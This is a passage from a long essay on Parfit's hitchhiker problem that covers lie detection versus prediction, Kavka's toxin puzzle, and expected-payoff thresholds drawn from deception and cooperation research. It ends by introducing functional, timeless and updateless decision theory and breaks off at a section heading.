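Yudkowsky and Soares first describe the driver as a lie detector and later as someone who helps only if she predicts that the agent will pay. These abilities differ because a lie detector shows only whether a person believes what she is saying, not what she will do. A hitchhiker who sincerely but wrongly expects to pay will pass any lie detector. She gets the ride, keeps her $1,000 and ends with the full $1,000,000, whereas a good predictor would have left her in the desert.

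The two abilities are equivalent only if people know what they will do. Parfit ensures this by assuming that his traveller would believe he was going to pay only if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise assume that their agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival.

Without some such assumption, the driver's accuracy depends partly on how well the hitchhiker predicts her own conduct. Suppose that he reads her beliefs correctly 99% of the time, that her forecasts are right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. He predicts her choice correctly when both of them are right or both are wrong, so his accuracy is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 89%. Her mistaken forecasts cause nearly all of his errors. If her forecasts were no better than a coin toss, he would be right half the time however well he read faces.

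The driver has reason to ask more than one question, and in Yudkowsky's telling he does. Besides asking whether the traveller will pay, he may ask whether she has thought through what she will do. A traveller who hasn't thought ahead can sincerely say she will pay, because she has made no prediction that contradicts it. Answering the second question requires her to make one, and he can watch her face as she does.

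The driver may also ask whether the traveller is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think something else in the city. This question is for a traveller who foresaw that she would refuse to pay and is holding on to a more convenient thought until she is in the car. Gauthier doubts that anyone could arrange to hold one view of what is rational now and another later. If someone could, he adds, the other person would presumably notice, and the assurance would be useless.

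These questions help the driver better predict whether a traveller will pay, unless she has thought carefully and is still mistaken about herself.

### How the chain can break

A traveller who is wrong about her own trustworthiness can gain a little or lose a lot. If she believes that she always keeps her word, and discovers at the cash machine that she doesn't, she gains $1,000 at the driver's expense. But if she has read a lot of decision theory and wrongly takes herself for a strict follower of CDT, she predicts that she will refuse to pay, and the driver leaves her, although she would have paid out of habit. She loses $999,000, and he loses the $1,000 she would have paid.

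In purely selfish terms, successful self-deception would leave the hitchhiker $1,000 better off than trustworthiness would. If a hypnotist made her trustworthy, she would pay and be left with $999,000, but if the hypnotist only made her *expect* to pay, she would keep the whole million. It is difficult to produce such a false belief in oneself on purpose, however, because a person who remembers why she adopted it will also remember that it is false.

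A traveller who has trained her face can hide what she believes. A liar who can do this gets the ride and keeps the fare. But the same control hurts an honest traveller if the driver notices it, because he can't learn anything from her expression. He has to rely on how often strangers pay, and he may well drive on. An honest traveller who blushes whenever anyone questions her has a similar problem, since her blush doesn't show whether she is lying. Anyone who really is going to pay would therefore want the transparency Parfit describes, even though it sounds like a handicap.

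Finally, the hitchhiker may change her mind. In this case her forecast was reasonable, she was sincere, and the driver read her correctly, but she still doesn't pay. Gauthier notes that someone who intends to do something, and believes she will do it, can always change her mind later. The hitchhiker gains $1,000 by changing hers, so an obvious plan is to be sincere at the roadside and change her mind in the city.

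### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983) explains in *The Toxin Puzzle* why this plan fails. Gauthier's version, which features a shrewd scholar, is close to the desert case. In Kavka's original, an eccentric billionaire offers the million dollars, and a brain scanner that you fully trust checks at midnight whether you intend to drink the toxin. By ten in the morning the money is either in your account or not, and you wouldn't drink until that afternoon.

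You sign, planning to collect the money without drinking the toxin. Then you realise that if you still have this plan at midnight, you won't intend to drink. So you decide to form the intention before midnight and drop it afterwards. But someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't have it, and Kavka writes that at most you intend to intend.

Your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking the toxin. If you don't drink, you could forfeit all your assets to your least favourite political party, or have a hitman kill you. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnotism and forgetting the relevant facts. You then think of Newcomb's problem and hope to find that earlier winners went on to drink. Your nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has had the offer before. In an alternative version, he finds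 that past winners drank less often than past losers.

The toxin puzzle differs from Newcomb's because the nephew's report removes any evidence that people who drink are more likely to win. The billionaire tests only whether someone sincerely intends to drink and doesn't care whether she does. The driver cares about sincerity because he wants to be paid. The toxin puzzle therefore isolates one part of the hitchhiker's difficulty, which is whether someone can intend to do what she expects to have no reason to do.

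Kavka thinks an agent cannot intend to do something she has no reason to do, at least when she has substantial reasons not to do it. He takes intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for the act, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If intentions were commands to oneself, she could just give the command at midnight. The million dollars is an excellent reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but it is no reason to drink it, because drinking does nothing to get the money. Kavka compares intentions to beliefs, which we can't adopt merely because we would like to have them.

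*Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (2024) treats the scanner as a fallible lie detector and compares four courses of action, which combine intending or not intending to drink with telling the truth or lying. For a prize M and a detector that catches lies with probability P, someone who falsely claims that she will drink can expect M − PM. With a million dollars and 99% accuracy, this is $10,000, the same as a liar can expect in the desert. Intending to drink may have a far higher expected payoff, but if Kavka is right that nobody can choose an intention for its payoff, this calculation won't solve the puzzle.

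Some philosophers go further and hold that the benefits of having an intention, called "state-given" reasons, are not really reasons to form it. Semerani (2025) discusses this explanation of the puzzle in *Intentions, action, and reasons*. The view seems too strong because, as Rudy-Hiller (2019) points out in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, people do sometimes form intentions for the sake of such benefits. Someone may choose between two plans tonight just to get the question off her mind and work on something else. Unlike the person offered a million dollars in Kavka's toxin puzzle, she has a reason to carry out whichever plan she picks.

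Gauthier thinks you should drink, but, as Rudy-Hiller notes, he agrees with Kavka that you can't intend to do what you believe you will have no reason to do. He thinks you will have a reason to drink, because forming the intention and carrying it out is the best course of action you can choose. On his view, a reason for acting can derive from a reason for forming the intention, though most people would expect the reverse. So he and Kavka disagree mainly about what you have reason to do the next day.

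The philosopher Michael Bratman is more cautious. In Rudy-Hiller's summary, he allows people to consider the benefits of having an intention as long as they expect that carrying it out will be rational. He calls this the Linking Principle. Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of such a principle. The strong version forbids an intention if you believe that, if you reconsidered it when the time came, you should revise it. The weak version forbids it only if you believe that you should both reconsider and revise it.

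The difference could matter in the desert if the hitchhiker expects to walk to the cash machine and pay without reconsidering, but knows that she would rationally refuse if she did reconsider. Under the strong version she may not promise, while under the weak version she may, provided that it is rational for her not to reconsider. Many people probably do pay what they owe in this way. But a follower of CDT would ask why she shouldn't reconsider when doing so would save her $1,000.

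### Is the obstacle a missing reason or a forecast?

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, doubts that a missing reason is the basic obstacle. He imagines a man called Ted, who drinks every toxin near him. At first Ted mistakes them for water or iced tea, and later he drinks them in his sleep. He eventually discovers that an evil genius is determined to make him drink any nearby toxin that won't kill him, unless the genius knows that Ted will drink it intentionally anyway. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it.

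When the billionaire makes him the offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway and might as well intend to. Tomorrow he will have no reason to drink it, but no reason to abandon his intention either, since abandoning it wouldn't save him from being ill. He decides to stir the toxin into a milkshake in his kitchen just after noon, and he seems to have formed the intention that wins the prize.

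Ted has no more reason to drink than anyone else, but he is confident that he will. Mele's story suggests that the rest of us can't intend to drink because we are convinced that we won't. Mele illustrates this with the principle that nobody can intend to do something while believing that she won't, or probably won't, do it.

Rudy-Hiller accepts Ted as a counterexample to Kavka's principle but thinks the forecast needs its own explanation. He distinguishes reasons that would justify an act from motivating reasons, which are states of mind that explain why someone did it. On his account, you cannot intend an act if you believe you will have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. Ted expects to have such a reason, because he will still have his intention and will gain nothing by dropping it. Most people offered the toxin can't see what would move them to drink it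 once they had the money.

Mele's diagnosis fits Parfit's claim that nobody can decide to do what he *knows* he will not do, because in both cases the obstacle is a belief about one's future conduct. So a hitchhiker who pays her debts as reliably as Ted drinks toxins could promise sincerely even if she thought paying was irrational. On Rudy-Hiller's account, too, her habit might supply the motive she needs.

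So a traveller can accept CDT as a theory and still get the ride, as long as she knows she won't follow it at the cash machine. She is stuck only if she believes both that paying will be irrational and that she will do whatever is rational. This shows that a sincere promise requires less than Kavka and Gauthier suppose, though it doesn't help to show that paying *is* rational.

### Expressions and face shapes

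So far, the driver has read an expression that results from the hitchhiker's forecast. Now imagine a driver who judges people by the shape of their faces. He has noticed that travellers with square jaws nearly always pay and others hardly ever do, so he gives rides only to people with square jaws. If he too is right 99% of the time, he will collect as many fares as the driver who reads expressions, and you couldn't tell from their success rates which method each driver used.

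The two drivers are very different for the hitchhiker. If she had been going to refuse to pay the first driver, she would probably have expected to refuse, and her expression would have been different. The second driver goes by the shape of her jaw, which doesn't depend on whether she will pay, so a square-jawed woman gets a ride even if she is going to refuse, and a round-faced woman can't improve her chances by being trustworthy.

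Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction with the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is therefore a sign of cancer, but giving it up doesn't reduce anyone's risk. They reason that a predictor's guess depends in some sense on what the agent will do, while a lesion doesn't depend on her future decisions. Two calculators working on 6288 + 1048 will agree because they are doing the same sum, but if both happen to be pink, painting one green won't change the other's color.

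Yudkowsky distinguishes the cases by asking whether a causal decision theorist would accept a binding commitment in advance. Before Newcomb's predictor examined her, she would eagerly bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill the closed box. She would not bind herself against smoking, because that would deprive her of a pleasure without affecting the lesion.

The same test works for the hitchhiker. If the driver reads expressions, taking a pill that makes her pay on arrival would raise her chance of a ride from 1% to 99%, provided she took it before he looked at her. If he reads jaws, the pill wouldn't change her chance of a ride, but it would cost her $1,000 whenever she got one. An evidential decision theorist who didn't know what her own jaw looked like might treat her willingness to pay as good news about it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the standard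 version of EDT makes this kind of mistake about the lesion.

As evidence of what the hitchhiker will do, her reputation falls somewhere between her expression and her jaw. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* suggests that modelling how another agent decides is in many ways similar to judging her by reputation. A driver who has heard that the hitchhiker always pays knows what her way of making decisions led to in the past. If she still decides in the same way, her reputation is good evidence of what she will do in the city, and it would have been different if she had been the kind who refuses to pay. If she has changed since then, her reputation is no better evidence of her present choice than her jaw is.

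A similar qualification applies to expressions. Her face would have looked different if she had been going to refuse because she reasons differently about promises, but not if she had been going to refuse because of a change of heart at the cash machine. Her expression reveals how she makes decisions, and it reveals her choice only to the extent that the choice follows from that. A causal decision theorist will say that once she is in the city, the only thing still open to her is a change of heart. Opponents of causal decision theory reply that her choice at the cash machine results from the way of deciding that the driver detected. Both sides can agree that her decision has no bearing on the ride with the other driver, who judges people by their jaws.

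### A driver who simulates his passengers

Even a causal decision theorist might have reason to pay a driver who predicts by simulating the hitchhiker. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin from the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem should perhaps give some probability to being in a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the closed box. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million, so CDT might recommend taking one box.

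The idea carries over to a driver who scans the hitchhiker at the roadside and simulates her arrival in the city. He gives her a ride only if the simulated hitchhiker pays. Suppose the simulation is so good that neither the hitchhiker nor her copy can tell which one she is. A woman who finds herself at the cash machine then has to accept that she may be the copy, and that the real hitchhiker may still be in the desert, waiting for the driver to decide.

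Let h be the probability she gives to being the copy, and suppose that the real hitchhiker will pay if she gets to the city. If the woman at the cash machine is the copy, paying causes a rescue worth $999,000 after the fare. If she is the real hitchhiker, paying costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends paying when

h × 999,000 > (1 − h) × 1,000,

which is true whenever h is greater than one in a thousand. With one simulation and no way to tell, a probability near one half would be natural, so this is an easy condition to meet.

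The argument needs the copy to care what happens to the woman in the desert. A copy that cared only about its own experiences would have no reason to pay so that she gets a ride. The real hitchhiker must also remain uncertain whether she is real. If she noticed something in the city that the driver had left out of his simulation, she would know that she was real, and under CDT she should keep the money. Finally, the simulation must contain someone who can wonder where she is. A driver who makes a few notes about the hitchhiker's character may predict her just as well, but she could not suspect that she was in the prediction, because notes contain no one who can wonder.

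Cooper and colleagues study Newcomb-like problems. They prove that under certain conditions, a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs about where she might be can follow the policy that was best in advance. One of their approaches doesn't model the world as running simulations. But the simple argument that she might be a copy of herself requires a copy, and a driver who only reads her face doesn't create one.

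The hitchhiker can forecast what she will do in the city without simulating herself there in detail. Parfit's traveller reaches his forecast from the general fact that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Even if the hitchhiker did picture the cash machine vividly, the woman she pictured could not wonder whether she was real. So a follower of CDT who has got past a face-reader can be sure that she is in the city and that her ride is over, and she will keep the $1,000.

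## How accurate the driver must be, and how well people detect lies

A real driver sometimes leaves behind a hitchhiker who would have paid him, and sometimes takes one who then keeps her money. Both mistakes reduce the advantage of being trustworthy, and if he made enough of them, a hitchhiker who was going to refuse would do as well as one who was going to pay. He can make many mistakes before that happens, because the hitchhiker's life is worth so much more to her than the fare. The driver has less to gain, so he must be considerably more accurate to benefit from offering rides.

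### The hitchhiker's break-even point

Let p be the chance of a ride for a hitchhiker who would pay in the city, and q the chance for one who would refuse. If being rescued is worth L and the fare is c, a payer can expect p(L − c) and a refuser can expect qL. The payer does better when p(L − c) is greater than qL, which is the same as

p/q > L/(L − c).

If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, payers do better on average than refusers as long as the driver is more than about 1.001 times as likely to take them. For example, if he takes 500 of every 1,000 refusers, he only has to take 501 of every 1,000 payers.

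A driver who is 99% accurate with both kinds of hitchhiker gives payers an expected $989,010 and refusers $10,000, but payers would still do better with a far less accurate driver. If he judges each kind correctly with probability a, so that p is a and q is 1 − a, payers and refusers do equally well when a = L/(2L − c). This is about 50.03%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The margin is this small only because the fare is a thousandth of what the rescue is worth. We can also ask how high the fare could go before refusers did as well as payers. Setting p(L − c) equal to qL and solving for c gives

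highest price = L(1 − q/p).

At 99% accuracy this is about $989,900, so she would do better as the kind of person who pays nearly everything the rescue is worth to her. The figure falls to about $333,000 at 60% accuracy and about $39,000 at 51%. It reaches zero when the driver believes liars as often as he believes honest people.

The highest price worth paying depends on the ratio of p to q, so a driver's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to it. A generous driver might take 99% of payers and 98% of refusers, while a suspicious one takes 2% of payers and 1% of refusers. If half of all hitchhikers are honest, both drivers are right 50.5% of the time. But the highest price worth paying is about $10,000 with the generous driver and $500,000 with the suspicious one. With the suspicious driver, being honest doubles a traveller's chance of rescue, from 1% to 2%, and she pays only if he takes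 her.

### The driver's calculation

Suppose the trip costs the driver $600 in fuel and time, and the traveller promises to pay him $1,000. He gains $400 if the traveller is honest and loses $600 if not, so he breaks even if 60% of his passengers pay. If only half of stranded travellers are honest and he can't tell them apart, the promise is worth $500 to him on average, and he should leave the traveller behind.

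Reading faces helps the driver only if it raises the share of his passengers who pay to 60%. If half of travellers are honest and he judges both kinds equally well, he must be right 60% of the time. At 99% accuracy, a promise from someone he judges honest is worth $990 on average, so the trip is well worth making. At 55% it is worth $550, so he should drive past even the travellers who look honest to him. An honest hitchhiker then gains nothing from her honesty, although 55% is far above the 50.03% accuracy at which being honest would have benefited her.

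More generally, if s is the share of honest travellers and k is the cost of the trip, he should take the people he believes when

s × p × (c − k) > (1 − s) × q × k.

Here p is the chance that the driver believes a traveller who will pay, and q is the chance that he believes one who won't. If he acts on his beliefs, these are also the two travellers' chances of a ride. If half of travellers are honest, p/q has to exceed 1.5.

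A very honest population causes a different problem. If 80% of travellers are honest and the driver is 55% accurate, about 77% of the people who look dishonest to him would pay. He should take them too, so everyone gets a ride and refusers end up $1,000 richer than payers. Honest travellers do better only when the driver is accurate enough, given how many travellers are honest, for his impressions to change whom he takes.

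The driver can also ask for more money. If half of hitchhikers are honest and he judges them with 55% accuracy, a fare of $1,100 would cover his costs, and a hitchhiker could rationally want to be someone who would pay up to about $182,000. The bargain fails at $1,000 because that fare is too low for the risk he runs. He can easily fix this by raising the fare, as long as the higher fare doesn't make honest hitchhikers dishonest.

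### When everyone is both driver and hitchhiker

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier worked out a threshold for a whole population of constrained maximisers, who keep their agreements, and straightforward maximisers, who break them when they would gain by it. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

Gauthier scored the possible results of a meeting between two people from 0 to 1. Someone who keeps an agreement while the other breaks it gets 0, and the one who breaks it gets 1. In his example, each gets 2/3 if they cooperate and 1/3 if they don't. He also used the letters p and q, but his p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate, and his q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will be fooled and exploited.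 Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

A constrained maximiser starts from the 1/3 she would get without cooperating. With probability rp she meets one of her own kind, they recognise each other, and she gains another 1/3. With probability (1 − r)q she meets someone who exploits her, and she loses her 1/3. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3, and with probability rq he exploits someone and gains 2/3. Comparing the two totals, constrained maximisers do better when

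p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

The ratio p/q must exceed 3 if half the population are constrained maximisers, 11 if only a tenth are, and 2 even if almost everyone is. The hitchhiker case required a ratio of only 1.001.

Part of the difference comes from the payoffs. Gauthier's cheat gains twice as much from a successful deception as an honest person gains from cooperating, whereas a hitchhiker who refuses to pay gains only a thousandth more than one who pays. This ratio is the 2 in his formula, and with the hitchhiker's payoffs it would be 1.001. The remaining term, (1 − r)/r, represents the loss from trusting the wrong people. The hitchhiker never suffers this loss, because she gets her benefit first and only the driver can lose by trusting. Gauthier's people face both the driver's risks and the hitchhiker's, so they suffer from their own misjudgements as well as other people's.

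### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training from the experimenters and no equipment such as a polygraph. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements from 16 speakers. Each statement lasted a little under a minute, and in most studies half of the statements were lies.

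The judges were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but small samples explain much of this spread. Judges were also inclined to believe people. They believed 61.34% of true statements but caught only 47.55% of lies.

If a driver believed hitchhikers at these rates and took everyone he believed, p would be 0.6134 and q would be 0.5245. Payers could expect about $613,000 and refusers about $524,500. The ratio of p to q is about 1.17, well above 1.001, and the highest price worth paying is about $145,000, or about $131,000 using the rounded figures of 61% and 47%. So a hitchhiker who expects a driver with only ordinary skill at detecting lies still has good reason to want to be trustworthy.

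In the studies with equal numbers of truths and lies, Bond and DePaulo found that 54.12% of the statements judges believed were true. At that rate, a promise of $1,000 that the driver believes is worth about $541 to him, so he loses $59 on average by making the $600 trip.

Gauthier's constrained maximisers fail too, even on a favourable reading of the figures. Suppose that two of them cooperate only if each believes the other, which happens about 38% of the time (0.6134 × 0.6134). Suppose also that a cheat can exploit an honest partner only if he recognises her as honest and she believes him, which happens about 32% of the time (0.6134 × 0.5245). The ratio is again 1.17, but Gauthier's formula requires more than 2, however honest the population is.

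These calculations treat detecting a lie as the same as predicting whether someone will pay, which is accurate only if hitchhikers know what they will do. They also use averages over many kinds of lie, most of which mattered far less to the speaker than a ride out of the desert would. Fear makes people look less honest whether or not they are lying. Judges who watched silent video believed 54% of speakers with no special reason to be convincing, but only 47% of those who had one. A desperate hitchhiker might therefore be less likely to get a ride, even if she meant to pay. But if fear lowered p and q by the same number of percentage points, their ratio would rise slightly, to about 1.2, so honesty would still help her.

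It is less clear whether high stakes also make lies easier to detect. In experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, lies were slightly easier to detect when the speakers were more motivated, but a comparison across all the studies found no such effect.

### What a face shows

Yudkowsky's driver is Ekman, who watches the traveller's face for microexpressions. Yet in 1969 Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen predicted that the face would give away less than the hands or feet, because people have more practice at controlling it. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who saw only the face did no better than chance. But judges who saw only the body did no better, so the prediction that the body would give away more failed.

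Judges who could hear the speaker did better. Overall they were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. They also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who can only watch fall back on a stereotype of the liar as tormented and ashamed, which fits nervous people at least as well as liars. A driver with ordinary abilities should therefore pay more attention to what the hitchhiker says than to whether she blushes. It also helps to have seen her before, since judges with some previous exposure to a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those with none.

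Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained judges or gave them repeated viewings to analyse, so their work doesn't directly test microexpressions. A specialist might notice something that ordinary viewers miss. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan have found a minority of psychotherapists who are quick to spot lies about feelings, and some police officers who are good at spotting lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, pointing out that tests with only a few statements produce large measurement errors, and they devised a statistical method to correct for this. A few people will score high on a short test by luck, so a high score on its own doesn't identify a driver like the one in the story.

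People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) tests both explanations by pooling studies of which behaviour makes people seem deceptive and which behaviour actually goes with lying. People strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. But the larger problem seems to be that lying leaves few traces, in which case better information about the signs wouldn't help much. Of 158 possible signs researchers have examined, most had no connection with lying and the rest had only a weak one.

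Most people believe otherwise. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world think liars avoid eye contact, and that companies sell training in reading such signs.

Speakers also overestimate how much they reveal. In an experiment reported in *Why don't people lie more*, students at the University of California, San Diego recorded one true and one false account of a news event, and the experimenters rewarded them for being convincing. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but the viewers did little better than chance. A hitchhiker who shared the students' expectations would think it worth paying up to about $239,000, well above the $145,000 that Bond and DePaulo's figures support. Overestimating how well people can detect her lies would give her an extra reason to be honest.

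Bond and DePaulo's averages are still the usual starting point for this research. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses them using truth-default theory, on which people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. It focuses on the artificially equal mixture of truths and lies in most experiments. Levine explains that this mixture matters because judges do better with truths than with lies, so their overall accuracy depends on how many liars they meet. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, a driver would be right about 60% of the time if nine in ten hitchhikers were honest, and about 49% of the time if one in ten were, even though his skill would be the same. It is therefore safer to use p and q separately for the hitchhiker's decision than to use a single figure for accuracy.

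Some recent work relies on questions instead of demeanour. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) examines a method in which an interviewer asks someone for her opinion and then asks her to play devil's advocate against it. If she lied about her opinion, her second answer will give her real view, and the interviewer can compare the two. A driver could similarly ask the hitchhiker to make the best case for not paying, although the hitchhiker might make it well just because she has read some decision theory.

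### Predicting what a partner will do

The driver needs to predict what the hitchhiker will do, so experiments on predicting behaviour are closer to his problem than experiments on detecting lies. Several of these use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

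In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The players knew they would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Someone who intended to defect had good reason to seem cooperative, like a hitchhiker who intends to keep the fare. Each player predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

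Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five later ones, including three of their own. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation when his partner will cooperate, divided by the odds that he predicts it when his partner will defect. A ratio of 1 means he can't tell cooperators from defectors. The combined ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). Bond and DePaulo's figure for lies, on the same kind of scale, is 1.46.

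To convert this into a price, we need to know how often players trusted people who went on to defect. If they did so half the time, q is 0.5 and an odds ratio of 2.19 makes p about 0.69. The highest price is then about $272,000, with a confidence interval from about $127,000 to $360,000.

| Driver | p | q | Payer can expect | Refuser can expect | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | 0.99 | 0.01 | $989,010 | $10,000 | $989,900 |
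| Predicts like the players in Sparks and colleagues, if q is 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | $686,000 | $500,000 | $272,000 |
| Detects lies like the judges in Bond and DePaulo | 0.61 | 0.52 | $613,000 | $524,500 | $145,000 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | $499,500 | $500,000 | $0 |

The six experiments behind the combined figure gave very different results. In the first of their own experiments, Sparks and colleagues found no sign that players could predict each other's choices, while in the third the odds ratio was 4. The third was the only one in which players knew that their choices would be revealed, but leaving it out lowers the combined figure only to 1.99. The researchers excluded players who openly said that they would defect, since their partners always predicted this correctly.

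People guess less accurately when they don't know, while talking, that a game will follow. In Manson, Gervais and Kline's *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), 105 students chatted for ten minutes in groups of three, thinking the study was about small talk. Each student then chose, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or give it up so that the other student received $6. They gave up the money in 66% of cases. They correctly guessed whether another student had given them the money 109 times out of 206, when chance alone would have produced about 108 correct guesses.

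People who later watched the conversations on video did only slightly better, even when they knew what they would have to guess. An earlier experiment had linked four gestures to selfish play (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching the hands), but Manson and colleagues found that none of them predicted who would keep the money.

The students may have failed because they were judging others by themselves. In about 87% of their guesses, they expected the other person to make the same choice, to give or keep the money, that they had made towards that person. They guessed after making their own choices, whereas a driver has to predict before he acts. He can also ask directly about what he wants to know, so the experiments with an announced game are probably the better guide to his abilities.

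Other researchers have asked people to judge strangers from photographs or short silent videos. Sparks and colleagues mention several studies in which facial features or expressions helped predict cooperation or honesty. But in many of these studies the people being judged didn't know that a game was coming, so those who would defect had no reason to hide it. A still photograph also doesn't show how a person responds to a question, so anyone who relies on one is much like the driver who judges people by their jaws.

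We also need to know what share of people are honest when they have nothing to gain by it. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) found that between 23% and 60% of players cooperated, depending on how much both gained if they did. These figures may not carry over to hitchhikers, because the players chose without knowing what the other would do, while a hitchhiker at the cash machine has already received her benefit. But if the share of honest hitchhikers fell in that range, a driver who took people at random would collect an average of $230 to $600 on a promise of $1,000, and so would at best break even on a trip that cost $600.

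### Seeming trustworthy without being so

If drivers are this easy to fool, a hitchhiker might prefer to look trustworthy and keep the fare. Parfit raises this possibility when he discusses mutually beneficial agreements. Someone who is never self-denying but appears trustworthy can join such agreements, keep enough promises to protect his reputation, and break others in secret. He may do better than someone who really is trustworthy. Parfit then sets the possibility aside by assuming that everyone is transparent. He thinks this assumption could become closer to the truth if someone developed cheap and accurate lie-detector tests.

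A refuser gains almost as much by becoming honest as by learning to imitate honesty perfectly. If a 99% accurate driver believed a mimic as often as he believed honest people, she could expect $990,000, which is $990 more than a payer could expect. If he believed her less than 98.9% of the time, she would do worse than a payer. So if learning to imitate honesty takes more effort than learning to keep her word, and she would pay $1,000 to avoid the extra effort, she should learn to keep her word.

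The outlook is worse for honest people in general, because many people would benefit from being able to look honest, so the skill may spread. If mimics became common and looked exactly like honest people, drivers could learn nothing from faces and would stop trying to read them. Frank, who ran the 1993 experiment with Gilovich and Regan, had already explained in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) why this need not happen. He argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people keep agreements even when it isn't in their interest, and also produce expressions that are hard to fake. A hitchhiker who would feel terrible about cheating the driver shows it without trying, but one who wouldn't has to imitate an expression she doesn't control. Honest people can then find each other and share the benefits of cooperation.

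Manson and colleagues describe a difficulty for this view. If a signal is harder for cheats to produce but not impossible, they have a strong incentive to find an easier way, and natural selection would favour any mutation that let them produce it as easily as honest people do. The study's results suggest that some people may already be able to do this. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation were, if anything, more likely to be trusted by their conversation partner, after the researchers controlled for how that partner had played.

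But mimics can survive without driving out honest people. Frank observed that careful scrutiny takes effort, so people bother with it only when there are enough cheats to make it worthwhile. When cheats are rare, nobody checks, so cheats do better than honest people and become more common. People then check more carefully, and honest people do better again. The population ends up as a mixture of the two.

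The driver's calculation produces a similar mixture even if checking costs him nothing. Suppose the trip costs him $600, the fare is $1,000 and he detects lies at Bond and DePaulo's rates. If more than about 65% of travellers are honest, he should take even those who look dishonest, so refusers do slightly better than payers. If the honest share is between about 56% and 65%, he should take only those who look honest, and payers do much better. If travellers tended to copy whichever kind was doing better, the honest share would therefore settle near 65%. But if it started below 56%, he would stop for nobody, and honest travellers would have no advantage to make them more common. With a 99% accurate driver, the honest share would start to grow once it reached about 1.5%, and would keep growing until it reached about 99%.

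## How functional, timeless and updateless decision theory decide to pay

A hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT keeps her $1,000 in the city, however accurate the driver is, but one who follows any of three newer theories is supposed to pay. Yudkowsky described timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2009 and 2010, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. All three treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. The hitchhiker runs hers at the cash machine, but she also ran it, in effect, at the roadside when she worked out what she would do later. On these theories, she should choose as if she were determining the procedure's output on both occasions.

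### What depends on a decision

By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Their two calculators are related in this way, so if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, both would show a different answer. The calculators don't have to be perfect for this relation to hold. A cosmic ray might make one show a wrong digit, but its display is still good evidence of what the other shows.

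Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators don't need a common cause to agree. All calculators on Earth share some history, but a calculator built by humans would also agree with one built on the far side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of the same relation. If a scribe copies down what a calculator shows, the calculator causes her to write 7336, and she would have written something else if the sum had been different.

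Mere correlation, as in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't qualify. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives a similar example, an imaginary gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum is therefore evidence that a person has the gene, but it lowers her risk of death whether or not she has it. If her way of deciding had led her to avoid gum, her genes would have been the same, but a good predictor would have made a different guess.

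Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, challenged one-boxers to explain how it differs from cases like the gum problem. According to these theories, the difference is subjunctive dependence. A follower of FDT can therefore chew the gum and take only the closed box, a combination that neither CDT nor standard EDT recommends.

### The formula

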